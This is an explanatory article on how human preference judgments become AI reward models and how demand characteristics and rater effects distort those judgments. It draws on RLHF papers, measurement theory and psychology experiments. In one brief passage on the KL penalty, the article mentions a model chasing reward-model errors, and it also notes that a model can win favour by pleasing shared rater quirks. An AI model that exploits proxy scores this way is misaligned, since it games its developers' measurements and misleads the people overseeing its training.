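# Demand characteristics and rater effects in human preference data for AI training

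## How human judgments become a reward model

Human preference data are records of which of two or more AI responses a person judged better, or of the scores the person gave them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data to train and evaluate their models. The people who supply the judgments are usually paid contractors. The AI industry calls them annotators, while psychologists who study judgment call people in the same role raters.

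Psychologists have also studied for decades how such judgments go wrong, and two kinds of distortion matter most for preference data. Demand characteristics are cues from which people can infer what a researcher or employer expects of them, and these cues may change their answers. Rater effects are differences in scores that come from the rater rather than the thing rated, as when one annotator marks everything more strictly than another.

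### One comparison, step by step

The best-known use of preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A new language model has only learned to continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it produced the right name followed by unrelated scraps of web pages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds in the right form. They then use human comparisons to teach it which responses people prefer.

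Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the model produces two answers. Response A opens with a word of sympathy and gives the steps in a numbered list. Response B gives the same advice in three plain sentences. An annotator compares them using the developer's written instructions and picks A. The dataset records the prompt, the two responses and the choice of A, but usually not the reason for it.

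OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. To save time, they showed an annotator four to nine responses at once. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. These pairs are far from independent, because one person produced them all in one task. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into a single pool, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. The number of comparisons in a dataset can therefore be much larger than the number of separate human judgments.

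The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it until the responses that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score responses that no person has read, which makes the last step practical. The language model being trained writes answers to a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

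Because the score is only a stand-in for quality, developers hold the language model close to its starting point. For a response y to a prompt x, the algorithm maximizes roughly

reward(x, y) - β × log(P_now(y given x) / P_start(y given x))

where P_now and P_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model assign to the response. A large β keeps the model near its original behavior. A small one lets it chase the score, along with any errors in the score, which can grow in the process.

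The results explain why the industry adopted the method. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. They even preferred the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some developers now use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) extends nearly all of its analysis of annotators to that method too, because both methods train on the same kind of human choice.

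### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, a reward model needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength and took the chance that a judge prefers A to B to be A's share of the combined strength, s_A/(s_A + s_B). If each strength is the exponential of a score, s = exp(r), dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

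P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding five points to every response's score changes no prediction, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. For a gap of 0.3, exp(-0.3) is 0.741, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the higher-scored response is 1/1.741, or 0.574. The table also shows the loss, which training is meant to minimize. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's actual choice.

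| Score gap, r_A - r_B | Chance that an annotator prefers A | Loss if the annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 | 1.31 |

If 1,000 annotators compare the two answers about the wine stain and 574 pick A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is 0.3 higher than B's, so training pulls the scores toward that gap. This happens whether A's extra votes came from clearer steps or from the word of sympathy at the top. In practice, only a few people judge any one pair, and training combines evidence from thousands of similar pairs.

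The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single score for each response, plus some randomness. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well. But in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course, he notes that people's preferences drift while they label, depend on how a question frames the choice, and can be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

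### Choices and scores, training and evaluation

A pairwise choice records which of two responses is better, while an absolute score rates a single response, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. Some formats fall in between. Annotators for early versions of Claude marked their preference on an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with no midpoint, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" for training and keeps absolute scores separately.

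Which rater effects enter the data depends on whether annotators score answers or choose between them. A strict annotator might give the two wine-stain answers a 4 and a 3, while a lenient one gives them a 6 and a 5. Their scores differ by two points, but both annotators pick A. A fondness for numbered lists, however, affects both scores and choices.

Developers also use human judgments both to train a model and to measure how well it performs. Ouyang and colleagues used contractors for both. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness and harmlessness, the contractors put helpfulness first in labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For evaluation, they compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and scored overall quality from 1 to 7. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

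Errors in training judgments become part of the model's behavior, while errors in evaluation judgments give the developer a false picture of that behavior. An error common to both is hard to detect, because a model that has learned to please people who like numbered lists will do well with evaluators who like them too. Ouyang and colleagues ran a partial check on this. They hired a separate group of annotators who produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on four fifths of their annotators and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so personal quirks seem to account for little of what the reward models learned. But the new annotators came from the same vendors, and neither test would have detected a habit that the whole workforce shared.

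### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Measurement theory has terms for these problems, which a bathroom scale can illustrate. The construct is the quality someone wants to measure, in this case body weight. A person who weighs 68 kilograms steps on the scale ten times and gets readings scattered between 69.5 and 70.5. The scatter is random error, and averaging reduces it because high and low readings tend to cancel out. The mean of 100 readings typically has a tenth of the random error of a single reading. The scale also adds two kilograms to every reading. This is systematic error, and averaging does not reduce it.

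Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements agree, and validity is the extent to which they measure the intended construct. A scale that is consistently off by two kilograms is fairly reliable, even though its readings are wrong. Someone who corrected that error would still be using the scale invalidly if they treated its reading as a measure of physical fitness.

Preference data raise the same questions, but there is no reference weight to settle them. The construct is often helpfulness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect real preferences, that annotators may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will give the same answers next month and so do well on a test of consistency, even if the developer had a different construct in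 mind. To detect the mismatch, the developer has to ask annotators how they understand the criterion or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

The inconsistency that remains may bias ratings in one direction, which a larger dataset would not correct. Ghafouri and colleagues checked for this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. The difference does not prove which half was right. One possible cause is that the scale stops at 100, so a careless rating of a prompt that deserves 100 can only be too low, which would pull the average down.

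### Why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

With no true answers to check against, developers often check annotators against one another. The annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures need a baseline, because two people who flipped coins would agree on half of all pairs. Agreement coefficients subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. The simplest, Cohen's kappa, applies to two raters:

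kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, an observed agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of (0.726 - 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.45. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also be used with missing answers and graded scales.

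A low agreement coefficient doesn't necessarily mean the annotators are bad, because annotators can disagree about responses of similar quality even when nobody makes a systematic error. For example, if two responses' scores differ by one point in the Bradley-Terry formula, each annotator prefers the better one 73.1% of the time, and two annotators who choose independently will agree on only 61% of such pairs (0.731² + 0.269²).

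A high agreement coefficient can hide errors that raters share, because errors lower the coefficient only when they cause raters to disagree. Suppose two annotators always choose the longer response. They agree on every pair, so their kappa is 1, but if the longer response is better in only 60 of 100 pairs, both are wrong about the same 40. Hiring more annotators with the same habit would make the result look more reliable without correcting any of those errors.

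Whether agreement among annotators is desirable depends on their job. Coyne argues that agreement can support the data when annotators apply the designers' own standard or report on matters of fact, because they then have something to converge on. When annotators instead represent a population with varied views, their disagreement may accurately reflect those views, and a developer who demands high agreement would discard that information.

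### Where human preference data are still in use

When developers first trained models with RLHF, human judgment was the only workable source of preference data. Two substitutes have since replaced part of it. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct or its code passes a test. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely this way, though it still used preference-based reward models in a final round of training. The other substitute is the model judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a person.

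In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert writes that models have replaced people more in some tasks than in others. Models now write most of the example answers for fine-tuning. Academic studies find that model-generated preference judgments perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a "competitive moat". In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the tests and their correct answers.

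Developers still use this practice. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Ghafouri and colleagues consider preference-based supervision central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. In these areas a program can rarely confirm that an answer is right, so annotators' errors are hard to detect.

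Evaluation by human preference has also become a business. Lambert reports that Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies. He puts a typical contract for human training data at about $500,000, and says much of the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. He calls the collection and processing of these data the most opaque part of modern model training. Companies normally keep the instructions they give annotators private.

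## When an influence on an annotator counts as an error

Unlike body weight, a preference between two chatbot answers has no true value to measure against, so whether an influence on an annotator distorts the data depends on what the developer wants the judgment for. An annotator who sets aside personal taste to follow the company's guidelines does the job correctly if the developer wants to know which answer fits the guidelines better, but introduces error if the developer wants the annotator's own preference.

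### Three roles for annotators

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and finds that developers seldom make clear which one they have in mind.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own standard to cases the designers have no time to judge, so designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. Under the evidence model, an annotator's judgment is a reason to believe something, and designers should weigh it even if they first thought otherwise. It may be evidence about a fact, such as the safe dose of a drug, or about a community's views, such as whether a word offends people. Under the authority model, judgments count because of who gives them. A representative sample of the public acts as a small legislature, and the developer has reason to follow its decisions whether or not they match some outside standard. Coyne thinks annotators can have this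 standing only if they are representative and the developer has consented to it.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting data:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers, or measure agreement | Majority answer |
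| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement | Majority answer, usually |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers is a fair test | Share of annotators giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers is a fair test | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

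Suppose 60 of 100 annotators find a joke offensive. Under extension, "offensive" is the best guess at what the designers would say, and the other 40 answers count as mistakes. If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, the result is that 60% find the joke offensive, and recording only the label "offensive" discards the views of the other 40 people.

Developers can combine only some of these methods. A company that recruits a representative sample and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff no longer has a representative sample. But if designers want their model to follow community standards, extending their judgment means finding out what the community thinks. Evidence and authority can also be combined. A jury's verdict, for example, has force both because jurors tend to get the facts right and because the court picked them at random.

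In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as evidence. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which is extension, but their instructions told annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without specifying whose understanding of those words to use. Coyne suspects that such instructions lead annotators to pursue different goals within one dataset, and that this partly explains why they often agree so little.

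An earlier experiment gives the suspicion some support. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguished similarly between prescriptive annotation, in which people apply one written standard, and descriptive annotation, in which they give their own view. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions and 0.78 in the group that worked from detailed guidelines. The third group had to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but received only a short definition. Its kappa was 0.15, and its members disagreed about much the same posts as the people giving personal opinions, probably because they also relied on their own views.

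The rise to 0.78 is a success for a company enforcing a content policy, but in a survey of what people consider hateful, the same guidelines would have removed the variation the researcher wanted to record.

Coyne recommends matching the annotators' role to the quality being judged. Extension suits matters of style, because a company may decide how its own product sounds. Judgments of factual accuracy should be treated as evidence about the facts, and judgments of offensiveness as evidence about community views. Authority suits political controversies, such as whether a model should state who won a disputed election or decline to answer. Because "helpful" covers several of these qualities, Coyne recommends that developers collect separate judgments of each, with different annotators and instructions. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when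 they conflict.

### A blunt answer marked down for its tone

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan. Response A points out that the plan loses money on every sale and shows the arithmetic. Response B makes the same point after two paragraphs of encouragement. An annotator thinks A is better, but the guidelines call for a polite tone, so the annotator picks B.

Under extension this is correct work. The designers wanted politeness, and an annotator who picked A would have made the error.

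If the developer wants evidence of what users prefer, a choice made in deference to the guidelines loses information. If 70 of 100 representative annotators prefer A, but 50 of those 70 choose B because they defer to the guidelines, the dataset records 20 votes for A and 80 for B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score would be 0.85 points higher than B's based on the annotators' real opinions, but 1.39 points lower based on the recorded votes. If the question was whether the arithmetic is right, tone should not have affected the answer.

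If annotators are supposed to have the authority to decide, the guideline overrides them. The developer has settled the matter in advance while appearing to hold a vote. Coyne warns that a company can then present its model as the public's choice and seem to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

The dataset records a vote for B in every case, so nobody can tell from the data alone whether the vote is an error. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that crowdworkers faced with an ambiguous task tend to judge it from the standpoint of whoever set it, often knowing little about that person's goals. So even without a guideline, an annotator may favor politeness because it seems like something a company would want. A correct guess does no harm under extension, but under the other two models it still replaces the judgment the developer needed.

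Extension raises a separate problem if the guidelines also ask for directness. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons by what the written principles imply. In a consensus case, at least one principle favors a response and none opposes it; in a conflict case, principles favor different responses; and in an indifference case, no principle favors either. The principles determine the right answer only in consensus cases. When politeness and directness conflict, the annotator has to rank them, and until the designers rank them themselves, the annotator's choice can't be wrong by any standard. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) reports that Buyl and colleagues found that conflict and indifference cases make up a large portion of alignment data.

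The choice of standard can also change which annotators look unreliable. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied a dataset in which people of different ethnicities, ages and genders scored the harmfulness of AI-generated images from 0 to 4. One of their measures captures whether a group's higher scores go with a higher chance that an image is unsafe. Using the same ratings, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters ranked lowest on this measure when trained experts applying written guidelines decided what was unsafe, but groups of Black raters ranked lowest when the rest of the crowd decided. A developer who dropped the lowest-ranked raters would therefore have dropped different people depending on the standard. The researchers warn against using their measures to exclude anyone.

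### Values, readings and rater effects

Even when everyone knows the purpose, annotators can disagree for different reasons. In the wine stain example, one of the two answers opens with a word of sympathy. Two annotators may both understand "helpful" as "leaves the user better off" and still disagree because their values differ and one cares more about comfort. Or one may read "helpful" as supportive and the other as informative, though they agree about which answer is kinder and which has more information. Psychometricians call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Finally, an annotator may choose the first answer on the screen out of habit, which is a rater effect.

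Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a developer might personalize the model if annotators disagree because their values differ, but should fix the question if they disagree because they read it differently. Personalization would be a mistake if the annotators wanted the same thing and had only understood a word differently.

Preference datasets seldom show why an annotator preferred one response to another. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Among pairs on which at least one annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often several to one pair. They cited response length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the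 HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear requests in 20% and 22%. They cited mistakes in a response, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The evidence shows that disagreement follows recognizable features of the responses, but a disagreement about length could come from any of three sources. One person may enjoy detail, another may read "helpful" as "thorough", and a third may be impressed by a long answer without checking it.

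Anonymous choices cannot settle even a simpler question, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove. An even split between A and B fits three situations. Every annotator may be torn and choose at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference and the form may force them to pick. Letting people abstain exposes the missing preferences. Asking the same people twice exposes the firm split, through a simple relationship:

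disagreement between different annotators - disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ/2

Here τ measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. In the firm split, two different annotators disagree half the time, while each annotator always repeats the same answer. The rate of disagreement between annotators is therefore 0.5 higher than the rate at which annotators contradict themselves, so τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50% and τ is 0.

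Asking annotators the same question again can show that a difference between them lasts, but not why, because an interpretation of "helpful", a value and a habit of choosing longer answers can all be equally stable. Detecting different interpretations requires comparing annotators with each other.

### Testing for different readings

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis makes that comparison. A question shows DIF if people from different groups tend to answer it differently even when they have the same standing on the construct. Comparing people with the same standing is essential because a class that knows more algebra than another will do better even on a fair algebra question. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, separate such real differences, known as impact, from the gap that remains between students who know the same amount.

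To apply this to preference data, suppose annotators in two countries answer five yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it is accurate, complete, clear, practical and helpful. The number of times an annotator answers yes to the first four gives a matching score from 0 to 4. The analyst then compares judgments with equal scores. These figures are invented:

| Matching score | "Helpful" in country 1 | "Helpful" in country 2 | Odds in country 1 ÷ odds in country 2 |
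|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 36% | 2.67 |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 2.67 |

At a score of 3, the odds of "helpful" are 0.80/0.20 = 4 in the first country and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 in the second, a ratio of 2.67. The Mantel-Haenszel method pools these ratios across all scores. A pooled ratio of 1 would mean that the groups use the word alike. Logistic regression does a similar job with an equation:

log odds of "helpful" = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × group + b3 × score × group

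If b3 is zero, b2 gives a constant gap between the groups. A nonzero b3 means that the gap changes with the score.

In the example, annotators who judged responses alike on the other four questions still differed over "helpful", so something those questions don't measure affects how they use the word. Perhaps people in the second country don't call an answer helpful if it sounds cold. This does not necessarily make the question biased. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) treats DIF as a sign of a second trait, and advises keeping the question if that trait is part of the construct and rewording or removing it if not. Interviews about what annotators took the word to mean can show whether warmth is the second trait here. If it is, the developer has to decide whether warmth is part of helpfulness.

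The method also depends on the matching questions being sound. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions on which a group's true shifts, in log odds, are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose an analyst mistakenly uses the last question as the anchor, the question assumed to work identically for everyone. The first three questions then appear to have shifts of -0.8 and the fourth a shift of -0.2, while the group's average standing on the construct appears 0.8 higher than it is. Both accounts predict the same answers, so more data would not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst needs an outside assumption, for instance that most of the questions work alike for both groups. That assumption gives the right result here, but it would fail if most of the questions had the same shift.

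Such an analysis requires several questions about each construct and information about the annotators, which ordinary preference data rarely provide. It is also hard to know which groups to compare. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. People who read "helpful" as "comforting" may not share a nationality or an age. Statistical models can infer hidden groups from the answers, but only with further assumptions.

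A related technique, differential rater functioning, tests whether annotators apply the same standard to different kinds of material. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used it on about 50,000 social media comments rated by 10,000 people. They estimated how hateful each comment was and compared ratings of equally hateful comments. For the typical Black annotator, the odds of a higher rating were 1.42 times as great when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people. For the typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. Krippendorff's alpha was similar within both groups, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the pattern. The analysis cannot show whether the groups held different values or read the questions differently. Sachdeva and colleagues call the pattern "sensitivity" rather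 than "bias" because they see no true rating that either group could depart from.

### Whether a neutral judgment exists

One objection to the idea of distortion is that if no neutral judgment exists, an influence has nothing to distort. On this view, calling one annotator's judgment distorted is only siding with another's. Razeghi argues from hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, that nobody reads a principle without preconceptions. People's backgrounds shape what they notice in a case, and even a clearly worded principle leaves open how it applies. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) makes a political version of the argument. Almost anyone can endorse "alignment" while it stays abstract, but writing guidelines and hiring annotators require choosing particular values, and identity and power affect that choice.

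An influence on an annotator counts as an error only relative to a standard, which need not be neutral. A developer can set that standard by stating what the data are for. Denton and colleagues accept that crowdsourced answers contain no single truth, but they hold that a dataset's purpose should decide whether annotators rely on their own judgment. In their view, a developer who wants the data to reflect a platform's policy may ask annotators to set their lived experience aside. An annotator who then ignores the policy makes an error by that standard, even if the policy is bad. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let outsiders see the chosen standard and challenge it.

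This reply works only where the purpose determines an answer, and in many conflict and indifference cases it does not. Yet some influences are errors for any of the purposes Coyne describes. For example, an annotator whose choice would change if the two responses swapped places on the screen has not applied the designers' standard, reported a fact or represented the public. By contrast, a liking for long answers is an error if the designers want brevity, but a finding if they want to know what their users enjoy.

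## Demand characteristics in psychology and the size of their effects

Volunteers in psychology experiments may try to work out what the researcher hopes to find, much as crowdworkers judging an unclear task guess what its author wants. Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, gave the problem its name. His paper *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". These cues include campus rumors about the research, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the laboratory itself. The procedure can also be a cue, since anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will suspect that the researcher expects the score to change.

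Demand characteristics are the cues, and a demand effect is a change in behavior that the cues cause. An experiment can contain obvious cues without producing a demand effect.

### Orne's demonstrations

Orne describes an experimenter who asked some acquaintances for a favor and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in a short experiment, typically responded to the same instruction by asking "Where?"

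To test whether hypnosis makes people more obedient, Orne's team also looked for a task so pointless that people would normally refuse it. The experimenter gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits, took away the volunteer's watch, and said to keep adding neighboring numbers until he returned. Each sheet required 224 additions. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, volunteers picked up a card after each sheet, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They still tended to carry on for hours. When the experimenter asked afterwards, they described the task as an endurance test or something similar.

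Each group had only three or four people, and Orne called the work highly informal. The volunteers were also following explicit instructions and didn't have to guess a hypothesis, so the demonstrations show how much people will do for an experimenter, not whether they shift their answers toward the result the experimenter wants. As evidence that they do, Orne cited his own earlier study, in which an effect appeared only among people who could state the hypothesis. That study is more relevant, but people who noticed a change in themselves may have found it easier to guess the hypothesis.

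Orne's explanation was that volunteers want to be "good subjects". They believe in science, hope the study will succeed, and often ask at the end whether they ruined it. They work out the experiment's purpose and act in ways that support the hypothesis, mostly without consciously pretending. Orne suspected that very obvious cues could have the opposite effect, because people who are fully aware of the researcher's hopes may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

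### From a cue to a changed answer

Suppose an annotator's training materials praise the company's model for its warmth. This cue can affect the annotator's ratings only if the annotator notices it, concludes that the company wants warm responses to win, and has a motive to go along with the company or resist it. The annotator must also be able to change the answer, which is easy when comparing two responses of similar quality but much harder when judging whether a piece of code runs.

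Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, note that participants may know the hypothesis, be mistaken about it or have no idea of one. A mistaken annotator could push the data in a direction nobody at the company intended. According to the paper, participants who comply may fake a response, use imagination to produce it, or come to have the expected experience. In the last case, asking for honesty would not help, because the person is already reporting a real experience.

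In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth express the role of belief and motive mathematically. A person chooses the answer a that maximizes

v(a) + a × w × b

Here v(a) is the value of the answer to the person, apart from any wish to please the researcher. The strength of that wish is w, which is negative for someone who wants to defy the researcher. The person's belief about what the researcher wants is b, which runs from -1 (certainly a low answer) to +1 (certainly a high one). In the simplest case, v falls with the square of the distance from the person's natural answer a0, so that v(a) = -(c/2)(a - a0)². The best choice is then

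a = a0 + w × b / c

If w and c both equal 1, a person who would naturally give a stranger $4 out of $10 gives $5 when certain that the researcher wants generosity, and $4.50 when b is 0.5. Someone who doesn't care about pleasing the researcher (w = 0) gives $4 whatever they believe. If the first person were four times as reluctant to depart from their natural answer (c = 4), they would give only $4.25 even when certain. A cue can therefore completely change what people believe the researcher wants while barely changing what they do.

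### Expectancy, social desirability and being observed

Experimenter expectancy is bias that comes from the researcher's own beliefs about the result. Corneille and Lush describe a 2012 replication by Doyen and colleagues of an experiment on whether reminders of old age make people walk more slowly. Participants walked slower or faster depending on which result the experimenter expected. An expectation creates a demand characteristic when the experimenter reveals it to participants, for example through tone of voice. It can also bias the result without affecting participants' behavior, as when the experimenter misreads a stopwatch in the hoped-for direction.

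Social desirability is the wish to appear moral or admirable, whatever the researcher is trying to show. It can reduce compliance with the researcher's hypothesis. In a 2008 study by Nichols and Maner, which Corneille and Lush also discuss, people who scored higher on social desirability were less likely to confirm a hypothesis they had heard beforehand.

People may also change their behavior because someone is watching, which researchers often call the Hawthorne effect. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* (McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton, 2012) describes a study of 14 young offenders in a corrections unit. Three of the four kinds of behavior the researcher recorded changed once the young men knew someone was observing them. They did not need to guess the purpose of the observation for this to happen.

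Psychologists define demand characteristics differently. Orne later widened his definition to include all the cues and mutual expectations in a social situation, such as therapy. McCambridge and colleagues found the usage so varied that they recommend abandoning the term unless authors qualify it. Most attempts to measure demand effects use the narrower meaning, which covers only cues about what the researcher expects to find.

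### The average effect and its spread

Researchers can measure a demand effect directly by telling some participants, chosen at random, what the study is supposed to find. Coles, Wyatt and Frank (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, combined 252 estimates from 52 studies that used this method. On average, answers moved toward the stated hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31).

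Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), with a small correction for small samples. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a g of 0.21 is about a third of a point. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, the average person who received the cue would score higher than 58% of the people who did not.

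Psychologists call an effect of g = 0.21 small, but it would matter in preference data. Multiplying g by 1.81, a common conversion, gives the change in log odds, which is the scale the Bradley-Terry model uses for the gap between two responses. The result here is 0.38, enough to turn an even split into 59% against 41%.

Effects also vary so widely that the average of 0.21 is a poor guide to any particular task. Coles and colleagues reported a prediction interval of -0.46 to 0.89, which is where the effect in a new study would probably fall. A confidence interval, by contrast, describes only uncertainty about the average. The width of the prediction interval comes mostly from real variation, which they estimated as a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them. The combined standard deviation is √(0.28² + 0.18²), or 0.33, and a range of two standard deviations either side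 of 0.21 almost exactly matches the published interval. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are in the opposite direction to the hypothesis, and about a fifth are larger than 0.5.

### Stating an expectation and asking for a favor

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, using 11 standard economics tasks. In the dictator game, for example, one person decides how much money to share with another, who has no say. Some participants read that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to give more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected them to give less. The researchers called this a weak cue. The strong cue was a request: "You will do us a favor if you give more" (or less) than normal.

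With the weak cue, the groups pushed toward higher and lower responses differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. With the strong cue, they differed by 0.6 standard deviations on average, with a range of 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. In the dictator game, people asked to give less gave 42% less than people asked to give more.

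When de Quidt and colleagues asked participants afterwards what the researchers wanted, they found that the two kinds of cue had changed beliefs about equally. So the request probably did not work by helping participants guess the hypothesis. It may have made them more eager to help, or more certain of a belief they already held, though a question with two possible answers would not detect that added certainty. In another experiment, each participant made a choice before and after reading a request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

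Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tried the same kind of request in other tasks. Their participants priced lottery tickets, chose between earlier and later payments, and decided how much to donate to a food bank. The sample included 236 undergraduates, 756 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and 732 people on Prolific, which recruits research participants. The requests had much weaker effects than in the earlier study. When the researchers asked for higher answers, the undergraduates' answers rose by 0.10 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant. Their answers did not reliably fall when the researchers asked for lower ones.

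In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) again tested stated expectations, randomly telling 2,252 people on Prolific that the researchers expected a higher answer, a lower answer or nothing in particular. One experiment repeated the dictator game with $1. Another asked people to imagine being a veterinarian whose research harms animals now but will save more later, and to decide whether to quit. In the third, people read that images would make them feel warmer, colder or no different toward people who shared their politics, then saw the images flash by for 16 milliseconds. The researchers chose images that were very unlikely to have any effect of their own.

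Participants' beliefs about the hypothesis changed with what they were told, but their behavior did not. In the dictator game, 57% of those told that people would give more thought the hypothesis was that people would share a large part of the dollar, compared with 14% of those told nothing and 7% of those told that people would give less. The three groups gave 35, 32 and 31 cents, respectively. In the veterinarian story, 85%, 61% and 32% of the corresponding groups thought the researchers expected people to quit, while 58%, 55% and 53% chose to quit. Feelings toward political allies changed by less than a fifth of a point on a 100-point scale in every group.

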